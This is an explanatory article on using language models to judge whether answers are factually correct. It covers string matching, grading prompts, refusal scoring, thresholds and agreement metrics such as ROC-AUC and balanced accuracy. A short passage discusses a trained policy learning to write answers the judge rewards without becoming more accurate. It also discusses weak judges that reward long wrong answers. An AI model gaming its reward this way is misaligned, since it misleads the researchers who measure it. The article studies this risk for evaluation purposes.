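# Language-model judges of factual correctness: agreement with human labels and use as a training reward

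## Why free-text answers are graded by a language model

A language-model judge is a language model (a system of the kind behind ChatGPT) that decides whether another model's answer to a question is correct. It reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer (the answer that counts as correct), and returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers add up these verdicts to score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. They also use the verdicts as a reward when training a model. In both uses the judge replaces human graders, whose verdicts would be better but who cannot grade nearly enough answers.

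### What string matching gets wrong

Before language models took over the grading, simple programs did it by comparing strings of characters. Ordinary language makes this harder than it sounds. Take the question "Who captained Argentina at the 2022 World Cup?", with "Lionel Messi" as the reference answer, and six answers that a model might give:

| Answer | Exact match | Substring match | A person |
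|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | correct | correct | correct |
| Leo Messi | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Messi | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| The captain was Lionel Messi, then aged 35. | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Ángel Di María, who scored in the final after Lionel Messi's penalty | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| Diego Maradona | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

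Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the reference is "Lionel Messi", and exact matching rejects "Leo Messi", "Messi" and "Lionel Andrés Messi". Substring matching accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it accepts full sentences that include it. But it still rejects "Leo Messi", and it rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010".

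String matching also accepts some wrong answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer to "Who wrote *The Great Gatsby*?" that says Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. The program marks it correct because it contains the reference answer, "F. Scott Fitzgerald", although it never says who wrote *Gatsby*. This error is much rarer than rejecting a correct answer. On five systems' answers to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, string matching wrongly rejected 14.7% of all answers and wrongly accepted 1.1%.

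Exact matching is too strict, and more so with some systems than with others, which distorts their ranking. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compares exact matching with human grading on twelve systems' answers to 301 open-domain questions. InstructGPT, an early GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI that tends to answer in whole sentences, scored 12.6% by exact matching and 71.4% by human grading. An older system that copies short phrases from Wikipedia rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%. A version of InstructGPT that was given 64 example questions with their answers ranked near the bottom by exact matching but first by human grading.

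Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact matching had marked wrong. Half of them reworded the reference answer. Another fifth answered questions with many right answers, only some of which the reference listed, and 15% were more or less precise than the reference ("1960" against "July 4, 1960"). The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and from wrong references, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

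For an older test set, people tried to repair the matching by hand, writing each reference answer as a pattern that allows for variants. Systems' accuracy under these patterns was still about ten points below their human-graded accuracy on average. Someone also has to write a pattern for every question, and some right answers are hard to foresee. When asked what Beijing was previously called, one system correctly answered "Jicheng", but the reference was "Peking". Measures of text similarity don't solve the problem either. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, BERTScore, which compares two texts through a neural network's representation of their words, accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected right ones.

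### Human labels, and why training needs too many of them

A person can easily grade all six Messi answers. People read for meaning, can look up claims, and sometimes notice that the reference answer is wrong. Researchers therefore measure every other grader against the human label, which is the verdict of one or more people on an answer.

The human grades used to evaluate a judge are themselves slightly unreliable. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two of the authors graded 1,490 answers. They could use a search engine and did not know which system had written each answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those cases. Most of the disputes concerned questions without one fixed answer, such as the rate of corporate tax in Great Britain, which depends on the year. A judge that disagreed with one of these graders on 10% of the answers would have agreed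 with that grader at least as often as the other grader did.

Two or three people can grade fifteen hundred answers, but grading by hand is harder during training, which keeps producing new answers to grade. The model being trained, called the policy, takes a question and generates several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The training program then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make answers like the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so, and repeats the process with new questions. (GRPO, a widely used method of this type, compares each answer with the others to the same question.) The policy receives only the reward, never the reference answer, so it learns to produce whatever the grader rewards.

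Training requires more verdicts than people can practically provide. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained small models, of seven to eight billion parameters, to recall facts better. A typical run used 10,000 questions, with five answers to each, and went through the set eight times, which required about 400,000 verdicts. At half a minute per answer, people would need more than 3,300 hours to grade one such run, while all the training for the paper took about 80 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors. People also can't grade the answers in advance, because the model writes new ones as it changes during training.

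*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger run, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model over 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. No judge graded them. The tasks were mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final number with the known result or run the code against tests. Neither check works for a question about a football captain, and the obvious mechanical substitute, string matching, has all the faults described above.

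Yang and colleagues compared exact matching with a language-model judge as the training reward. Their Llama model (an open model from Meta) answered 30.2% of the Natural Questions test set correctly before training, 32.1% after training with exact matching, and 46.4% after training with the judge. Two other models showed the same pattern. One rose from 22.8% to 24.2% with exact matching and to 36.9% with the judge, and the other rose from 21.4% to 25.1% with exact matching and to 34.1% with the judge. They argue that exact matching fails to reward many correct answers, so the model too rarely gets a signal to learn from.

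In this comparison, the same judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, provided the training reward and graded the final test. A policy that had only learned to write answers this judge scores highly, without becoming more accurate, would also appear to have improved.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

To meet that worry, Yang and colleagues had people label 200 answers, half of them from before training and half from after. A judge's verdict and a human label can combine in four ways, and for these answers the counts were:

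| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: correct | 104 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) | 120 |
| Human label: incorrect | 0 (false positives) | 80 (true negatives) | 80 |

Two rates summarise the table. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 104 out of 120, or 87%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, here 0 out of 80. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. The string matching that Wang and colleagues tested, on different answers, had a TPR of about 80% and an FPR of about 4%.

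Overall agreement, 184 out of 200 or 92%, is less useful than the TPR and FPR because it depends on the mix of answers. A judge that accepted everything would agree with people on 60% of this sample, since 60% of the answers are correct. Its TPR and FPR would both be 100%, which would show that it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. For judges that return a probability instead of a verdict, ROC-AUC summarizes both rates across all possible cut-offs.

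The table gives fairly good evidence that the policy did not learn to fool the judge. If it had, the judge should have accepted some incorrect answers from after training, but it accepted none, and its agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%. However, the sample contained only 80 incorrect answers. A judge that wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in thirty would produce no false positives in a sample of that size about one time in fifteen. Over 400,000 verdicts, an error rate of that order would reward thousands of wrong answers.

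The effects of false negatives and false positives also depend on whether the judge is used for benchmarking or training. On a benchmark, they only distort the score, which false negatives lower and false positives raise. In training, a false negative makes the policy less likely to give a correct answer again, and a false positive makes it more likely to repeat a mistake.

### From truth classifiers to judges as reward

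The first judges of factual correctness were specialized models. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that tempt models into repeating popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. They graded the answers themselves but found this costly, so they built an automatic grader by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3, which means training it further, on about 22,000 answers labeled true or false. They had written some 6,900 of these as reference answers, and the rest were model answers labeled by humans. On answers from models not used in its training, the grader predicted the human verdict 90–96% of the time. That is a good result, but the grader needed thousands of human labels and covered only one benchmark's questions.

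By 2023 general-purpose models could grade answers when prompted. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT a question, the reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Wang and colleagues did much the same with the same model in April of that year, and neither group was convinced by the results. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the judge made slightly more errors than string matching did. Kamalloo and colleagues found that InstructGPT often accepted long answers with invented details. It accepted 30 of 47 such answers that people had rejected, while GPT-4, then new, accepted only 9. Kamalloo and colleagues still concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

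The gap between 30 and 9 helps to explain why "GPT-4-class" became a common term for a usable judge. The term refers to the level of ability at which grading by language models spread, and several later models, some of them free to download, have reached or passed that level. From 2025, researchers increasingly used such models' verdicts as a training reward as well as a score. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) still used GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, to assign rewards, with an answer earning 1 if the judge graded it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns against using a weaker judge, which may accept long but incorrect answers and so mislead the policy during training.

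Researchers now use stronger models as graders too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of 814 training runs on short factual questions, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as one of its judges. The model being trained could also reply "I don't know" for half a point, so answering earned more on average only where it was right more than half the time. Most of the judges were reference-free, meaning that they received the question and the answer but no reference answer and had to rely on their own knowledge.

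The reward often comes from a weaker judge than the strongest available model. Yang and colleagues needed tens of millions of verdicts across their experiments and chose a judge they could run on their own machines, partly to avoid the fees for a commercial model. Five of the judges in the study by Yue and Vance are open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, about the size of the policies they grade. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks with software tools, uses a much larger open judge, Qwen3-235B, after a check against human labels on 100 examples. On answer quality, that judge agreed with people 89% of the time, as did a model about a ninth of its size.

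## How a judge turns an answer and a reference into a label

A program copies the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer into the grading prompt, a fixed text that also contains any grading rules the researchers have written. The judge replies with a verdict, sometimes with reasoning before or after it. The program then finds the verdict in the reply and records 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". Researchers make choices at every step, and a different choice can change the label for the same answer from 1 to 0.

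### The prompt and the reply

The first prompts gave the judge almost no grading rules. Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 only whether the answer was correct according to the question and the "golden answers" (reference answers), and told it to "simply answer Yes or No". *PRCA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, used nearly the same prompt with GPT-4. Neither prompt contains a rule for incomplete answers, hedging or refusals. A judge will presumably reply "No" to a refusal, but its label for an incomplete or hedged answer depends on the model's own standard of correctness.

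In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled answers to hard mathematics problems using a prompt that sets out the judge's steps. The judge first copies out the final answer and compares it with the reference, which it must treat as authoritative. It then decides whether the two are consistent, allowing for differences in format and ignoring the derivation. The grader that Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, works similarly. The judge extracts a final answer, does not try to solve the problem itself, and accepts numbers within a small margin of error. A reply with no final answer counts as incorrect.

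A label records whether an answer agrees with the reference, so "consistency", the word in the *Libra* prompt, describes it well. Agreement is the same as truth only if the reference is right and complete. For the question "Was Star Wars a book or a movie first?", the reference in Natural Questions is "film", although the novel came out about six months before the film. A judge that follows this reference has to give the true answer a 0. Wang and colleagues list this as a factual error, but they kept such references and graded against them.

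The program also has to find the verdict in the reply. A search for the word "correct" would also match "the answer is not correct", so most prompts specify a format, such as a single letter or a verdict in double square brackets. Judges sometimes don't follow the format. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which used GPT-5-mini as the judge, counted an unreadable verdict as "not attempted". If that label were scored as 0, a correct answer could get no credit because of the judge's formatting.

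Whether the judge should reason before its verdict depends on the judge and on the answers. Wang and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt with GPT-3.5. The table compares three of them by the share of answers on which the judge agreed with the human label, for the longest and the shortest answers in their Natural Questions data:

| What the judge writes | Bing Chat's answers (about 50 tokens) | Answers of an older retrieval system (about 5 tokens) |
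|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.7% | 93.6% |
| Verdict, then a reason | 55.6% | 89.6% |
| Reasoning, then the verdict | 80.2% | 84.4% |

A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't improve it. This explains why asking for a reason after the verdict did not help, but not why it did so much harm. Reasoning before the verdict helped with long answers, where the judge first has to find the part that answers the question, but hurt with very short ones.

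Stronger judges gain little from reasoning when they have a reference. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade two large sets of answers with and without reasoning. On the first set, reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and the cost from $13.09 to $20.15. On the second, it lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 95.9%. A judge has more to work out without a reference. When Zhou and colleagues had judges grade mathematics answers from their own knowledge, models trained to reason at length were right 74–79% of the time, while other models were right 55–69% of the time.

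### Rules for doubtful answers

Most wrong answers are plainly wrong, and any of these prompts will deal with them. The prompts differ over answers that are partly right, or right with something added. The best-known rules come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, published at OpenAI. Their judge chooses among three grades:

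- **Correct**: the answer fully contains the reference and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect**: the answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted**: the answer does not fully give the reference, but does not contradict it either.

In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference is "Wout Weghorst". An answer that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. An answer that tells the user to look it up on the internet is labelled not attempted.

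All the prompts described here allow for different wording, and some mention aliases explicitly. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Robert Zimmerman" for "Bob Dylan". The reference list seldom contains such aliases, so the judge has to know that both names belong to the same person. Numbers need a separate rule, and the prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* includes an example in which "115k", "120k" and "124k" are correct and "113k" is not, which amounts to rounding to two significant figures. The human graders in Wang and colleagues' study marked misspelled answers as incorrect, so a judge that overlooked a typing error would have disagreed with them.

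Most rules allow extra detail that does not conflict with the reference. Goloburda and colleagues allow descriptive context but reject answers of the form "X or Y" unless both candidates are right. Under the stricter prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer is incorrect if it "adds a false claim" of any kind. If the reference is only a name, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether a further statement about the person is false, much as a reference-free judge does.

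The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is much more lenient. An answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and the judge has to ignore explanations and expressions of doubt. A correct guess is marked correct even if it starts with "I'm not sure", and a random guess counts as an attempt. An answer that names both van Dijk and Weghorst arguably "covers" the reference "Wout Weghorst", so a judge could mark it correct under this prompt, although it is incorrect under SimpleQA's rules.

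Judges differ most in how they treat partial answers. If a question asks for a day, month and year and the answer gives only the right year, SimpleQA's definitions class it as "not attempted", because it omits part of the reference without contradicting it. The *Cortex* prompt counts incomplete answers as incorrect. When a question has several right answers and asks for only one, Goloburda and colleagues accept any answer whose items are all on the reference list.

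SimpleQA's grader may not always follow the published definition. As a check on the data, Wei and colleagues had a further person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader classified 56 of the answers as incorrect. Seven of these were merely incomplete, for example a year where the question also asked for the month. (Wei and colleagues may have counted everything short of "correct" as incorrect in this check.)

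### One question under two sets of rules

The question from the beginning, "Who captained Argentina at the 2022 World Cup?", shows how much the rules can matter. The reference is again "Lionel Messi". The table applies SimpleQA's definitions and the *Cortex* prompt, as worded, to four answers, with the binary label in brackets:

| Answer | SimpleQA's definitions | *Cortex* prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Messi | correct (1) | correct (1) |
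| A forward from Rosario | not attempted (0) | incorrect (0) |
| Lionel Messi, who won his second World Cup that year | correct (1) | incorrect (0) |
| I don't know. | not attempted (0) | not attempted (0) |

The alias and the refusal each get the same grade under SimpleQA's definitions and the *Cortex* prompt. "A forward from Rosario" is true of Messi, but also of his teammate Ángel Di María. Under SimpleQA's definitions it is not attempted, while under the *Cortex* prompt it is incorrect because it is incomplete. The *Cortex* prompt also counts answers as not attempted if they are too vague to make a factual claim, so a judge might choose that grade instead. The third answer correctly names Messi but adds a false claim, since 2022 was his first World Cup title. SimpleQA's definitions still count the answer as correct because the false claim does not contradict the reference.

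A model that gave these four answers would score 50% under one set of rules and 25% under the other. Both sets are used to grade SimpleQA, because *Cortex* grades it with its own prompt. Two published SimpleQA scores are therefore strictly comparable only if the graders used the same rules. The gap should be much smaller on real answers, since most of them are plainly right or wrong.

### What becomes of a refusal

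A binary label has no place for "I don't know". If the program codes every grade except "correct" as 0, a refusal earns exactly as much as a wrong answer, and a model that guesses can only gain. Wei and colleagues report results for two models from 2024 that show the effect:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

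GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about nine points if only correct answers count, but it also gave far more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest a score in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*p*. With *p* = 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead.

The penalty *p* also determines when a model should answer rather than refuse. If the model's answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*p* points on average. A refusal earns 0, so answering is better only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% for *p* = 1 and 90% for *p* = 9. Wei and colleagues concede that the choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary. A model that assists doctors would need a different value from one that plays quizzes.

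A refusal is the right answer to some questions. Goloburda and colleagues removed information from a third of their questions so that nobody could answer them without asking for clarification. The judge labels each response to these questions "clarification" or "answered". A refusal counts as "clarification" and scores 1, while any definite answer scores 0. For ordinary questions, "refused" is a separate label and never counts as correct.

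### Graded scores and thresholds

A yes-or-no verdict hides how close the decision was. If researchers can read the judge's internal scores, they can recover some of that information. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes the token more probable. With *z*<sub>Yes</sub> and *z*<sub>No</sub> as the scores for "Yes" and "No" at the point where the verdict should come, the probability of "Yes" as against "No" is

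$$p_{\text{Yes}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

The probability of "Yes" depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "Yes" scores 3.2 and "No" scores 1.0, the difference is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. The formula ignores all other tokens, so it is only meaningful when the judge was going to write one of these two words. If the judge reasons first, the scores also depend on that reasoning, and the probability is often close to 0 or 1 because the judge has already reached a verdict in its reasoning.

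Researchers can also ask the judge for a number. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, had Llama 3 70B score answers from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. RAGAS, a software library for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a coarser scale of 0 (no alignment with the reference), 2 (partial) and 4 (exact). As Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, explain, the library asks the judge twice, with the answer and the reference in different orders, because judges can favor a text for its position. It divides both scores by 4 and takes the average:

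$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right)$$

The result is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that the judge found the answer partly right both times. It can also mean that the judge found an exact match in one order and no match in the other, which is a sign of an unreliable judge and gives little information about the answer.

A third way to get a graded score is to have the judge grade the same answer several times, with some randomness in its wording, and take the share of "correct" verdicts. Four out of five gives 0.8, and a majority vote turns that into "correct". Voting reduces the effect of chance but amplifies any bias in the judge. Suppose a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 70% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, a majority of five will accept that answer 84% of the time. A panel of different models may help more if they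 make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had three models label part of their data and sent every answer the models disagreed on to a person.

Each of these scores becomes a binary label, 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Hamidieh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for questions and at 0.9 for summaries and translations, where they wanted small differences to count. When they compared their judge with GPT-4o on 100 answers, the two gave identical scores to 93. Another five pairs of scores fell on the same side of 0.5, so only two labels differed. A threshold can thus hide differences that have no practical effect, but it can also turn a modest difference into opposite labels, as when two judges give the same mediocre answer 0.4 and 0.6.

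The right threshold varies with the judge. On a scale from 0 to 4, Zhou and colleagues used a threshold of 2 for their own judges, but for other judges they chose the value that gave the highest accuracy. ROC curves offer a more systematic way to compare the possible values. Chen and colleagues consider thresholds unreliable for judges trained to give scores. One such judge, the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM, rates answers from 1 to 10 and graded only 52% of their test answers correctly.

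### Small models trained only to compare answers

A judge that only has to compare an answer with a reference may not need to be a large general-purpose model. Chen and colleagues tested this with xVerify, a family of 14 judges with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They collected answers from 19 language models to 24 benchmarks, including mathematics, multiple-choice and short factual questions. GPT-4o labeled every answer twice, using two prompts. People then checked every answer in the test data. In the training data, they checked the answers on which the two labels disagreed and those to the harder mathematics problems.

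To train the judges to ignore an answer's form, Chen and colleagues also generated variants of the answers, writing the same number in several notations and rephrasing the closing sentence in over a thousand ways. This brought the training set to about 43,000 examples. The trained judge receives the question, the whole response and the reference, and outputs "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the response contains several answers, the judge checks whether later ones revise earlier ones and grades the final answer. If the final answer is unclear, it marks the response incorrect.

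The table compares some of these judges with GPT-4o. The "new benchmarks" are seven that Chen and colleagues left out of the training data:

| Judge | Accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Accuracy, new benchmarks | Short answers in the new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 97.0% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
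| xVerify, 3 billion | 97.3% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| xVerify, 14 billion | 97.2% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

The larger xVerify models are best described as level with GPT-4o, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they surpass it. On the new benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter judge beats GPT-4o by about 30 answers out of 6,468, and it is slightly behind on short answers. Matching GPT-4o is still remarkable for models that can run on one or two graphics processors. The smallest judge trails GPT-4o by less than a point overall on the new benchmarks, mostly because of mathematics, where it scores 91.9% against GPT-4o's 94.8%.

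These results come from judges that compare an answer with a reference. A model with half a billion parameters stores few facts, so it would probably do badly under a rule like the one in *Cortex*, where the judge has to recall that Messi had not won a World Cup before.

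## What ROC-AUC and other measures say about a judge

Chen and colleagues compared their judges by accuracy, which depends on the mix of answers and, for a judge that gives scores, on the threshold. Researchers who want to compare judges without choosing a threshold usually report ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a judge scores ten answers from 0 to 1, and people have labeled five of them correct and five incorrect:

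- Scores of the correct answers: 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40
- Scores of the incorrect answers: 0.92, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05

The judge mostly gives correct answers higher scores, but it gives one wrong answer 0.92 and one right answer only 0.40. Each threshold produces its own true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR:

| Accept scores of at least | TPR | FPR | J |
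|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the judge rejects everything, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. If a judge guesses, its curve stays near the diagonal between these corners, and the area under the curve is about 0.5. A perfect judge's curve goes straight up the left side, and the area under it is 1. In the example, the area consists of three rectangles: 0.2 × 0.4, 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 1.0, which add up to 0.84.

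More simply, ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. In this example, pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 25 pairs. The incorrect answer with 0.92 scores higher than three correct answers, and the one with 0.60 scores higher than one. The correct answer has the higher score in the other 21 pairs, and 21/25 is 0.84. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

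Ties matter because many judges return only a verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, all accepted answers get a 1 and all rejected answers a 0. A pair is then in the right order if the judge accepts the correct answer and rejects the incorrect one, and it is a tie if the judge treats both alike:

$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\right] = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

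With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, the AUC computed from verdicts is 0.70, while the AUC computed from the same judge's scores is 0.84. The two kinds of AUC are therefore not comparable. The expression on the right is also the definition of balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the specificity (one minus the FPR).

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 rejects one more wrong answer and no right ones. J rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also gives a J of 0.6, because the judge then accepts every correct answer along with two wrong ones. J counts both kinds of error equally, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.4 or 0.7. Someone who mainly wants to avoid rewarding mistakes would choose 0.7. The improvement may be partly luck, since the threshold was chosen to suit these ten answers. A fair test would need other labeled answers.

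### Agreement, kappa, F1 and balanced accuracy

For judges that return verdicts, papers report several other measures. Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> and subtracts the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own share of "correct" verdicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the check by Yang and colleagues, people accepted 60% of the 200 answers and the judge accepted 52%. By chance, both would accept 0.60 × 0.52 of the answers and both would reject 0.40 × 0.48, so the expected agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.504. The people and the judge agreed on 92% of the answers, which makes kappa 0.84.

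F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula does not include correctly rejected answers.

These measures react differently to the mix of answers. The table applies them to a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, and changes only the share of answers that are correct:

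| Measure | 10% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 81.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The judge's F1 is poor or excellent depending on who wrote the answers. Where 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.95, but its kappa and J would both be 0. However, kappa also changes with the share of correct answers, so kappas from different test sets are hard to compare.

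A judge that agrees closely with people can also give a biased score. If it agrees with them on a share *r* of a model's answers and all its errors go in one direction, the model's score will be off by 1 − *r*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that the errors can favor one model and penalize another, so the ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). With 96% agreement, that is eight percentage points. This is the worst case, but rankings also change in practice. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 79% of those answers were right, and the order of the ten best models changed considerably.

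Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy, or equivalently by J, because the purpose of a judge is usually to compare models. If a share *x* of a model's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\,(1 - x)$$

of them. If a second model's true share is higher by Δ*x*, its measured share will be higher by (TPR − FPR)Δ*x*, or J times Δ*x*. A judge with a J of 0.75 thus shrinks a true gap of ten points to 7.5. Agreement and F1 have no such direct connection to the gap. J also has the advantage that it does not depend on which verdict counts as "positive", whereas F1 does.

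In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. Judge A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has higher agreement with the labels (90% to 85%) and a higher F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five models to rank. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1. But they drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than random guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller among judges that people would seriously consider.

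The argument from the gap also leaves out noise in the judge's counts. In a second example, one in five responses shows the behavior. Judge A detects 25% of these cases and raises false alarms on 2.5% of the rest, while Judge B detects 20% and raises no false alarms. A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. But A's false alarms make its counts more variable, so it would need about a third more responses than B to detect a small difference between two models with rates near one in five. The correlation between verdict and truth is a better guide when the test is limited in size, because it accounts for both the gap and the noise.

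Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly because it measures the consistency of two graders, while the truth is known in their setting. The truth is less certain for factual answers, because human labelers make mistakes. Their other objection, that kappa depends on the mix of answers, still applies. They acknowledge that their argument for J holds only if the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model compared. If a judge is more lenient toward one model, this can't be detected from J measured on the pooled answers.

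In their data, J had a correlation of 0.88 with ROC-AUC but only 0.56 with F1. J and balanced accuracy can be calculated from verdicts alone, so they also suit commercial models whose internal scores aren't available. ROC-AUC is more useful when the threshold hasn't been chosen yet.

### How ROC-AUC became the usual measure, and what it leaves out

The custom of reporting ROC-AUC for factual judgements comes largely from *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for programs that check factual consistency. It puts eleven datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and factual claims into one format. Each example has a source text, a generated text and a yes-or-no label for whether the source supports the generated text. Earlier work often reported correlations with human ratings, but *TRUE* recommends ROC-AUC as "more interpretable and actionable".

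Other papers soon adopted ROC-AUC. *WeCheck* (2022), which trains a consistency checker, and *BUMP* (2022), which tests such checkers on summaries with small inserted errors, both note that it needs no threshold. This helped because the checkers ranged from word-overlap measures to large neural networks, and their scores had no common scale. The share of consistent texts also varied between datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) reports 10.6% for one set of summaries and 52.5% for a set of factual claims, so the same accuracy would have meant something different on each.

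Nahum and colleagues used ROC-AUC to choose judges. They used four different prompts to ask four language models to answer "1" for consistent or "0" for inconsistent, and recorded the probability of each token. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had the highest AUC and labeled most consistently, so they averaged the two models' probabilities and used 0.5 as the threshold. ROC-AUC can be used in the same way for grading an answer against a reference, though that task is slightly different from checking a source text.

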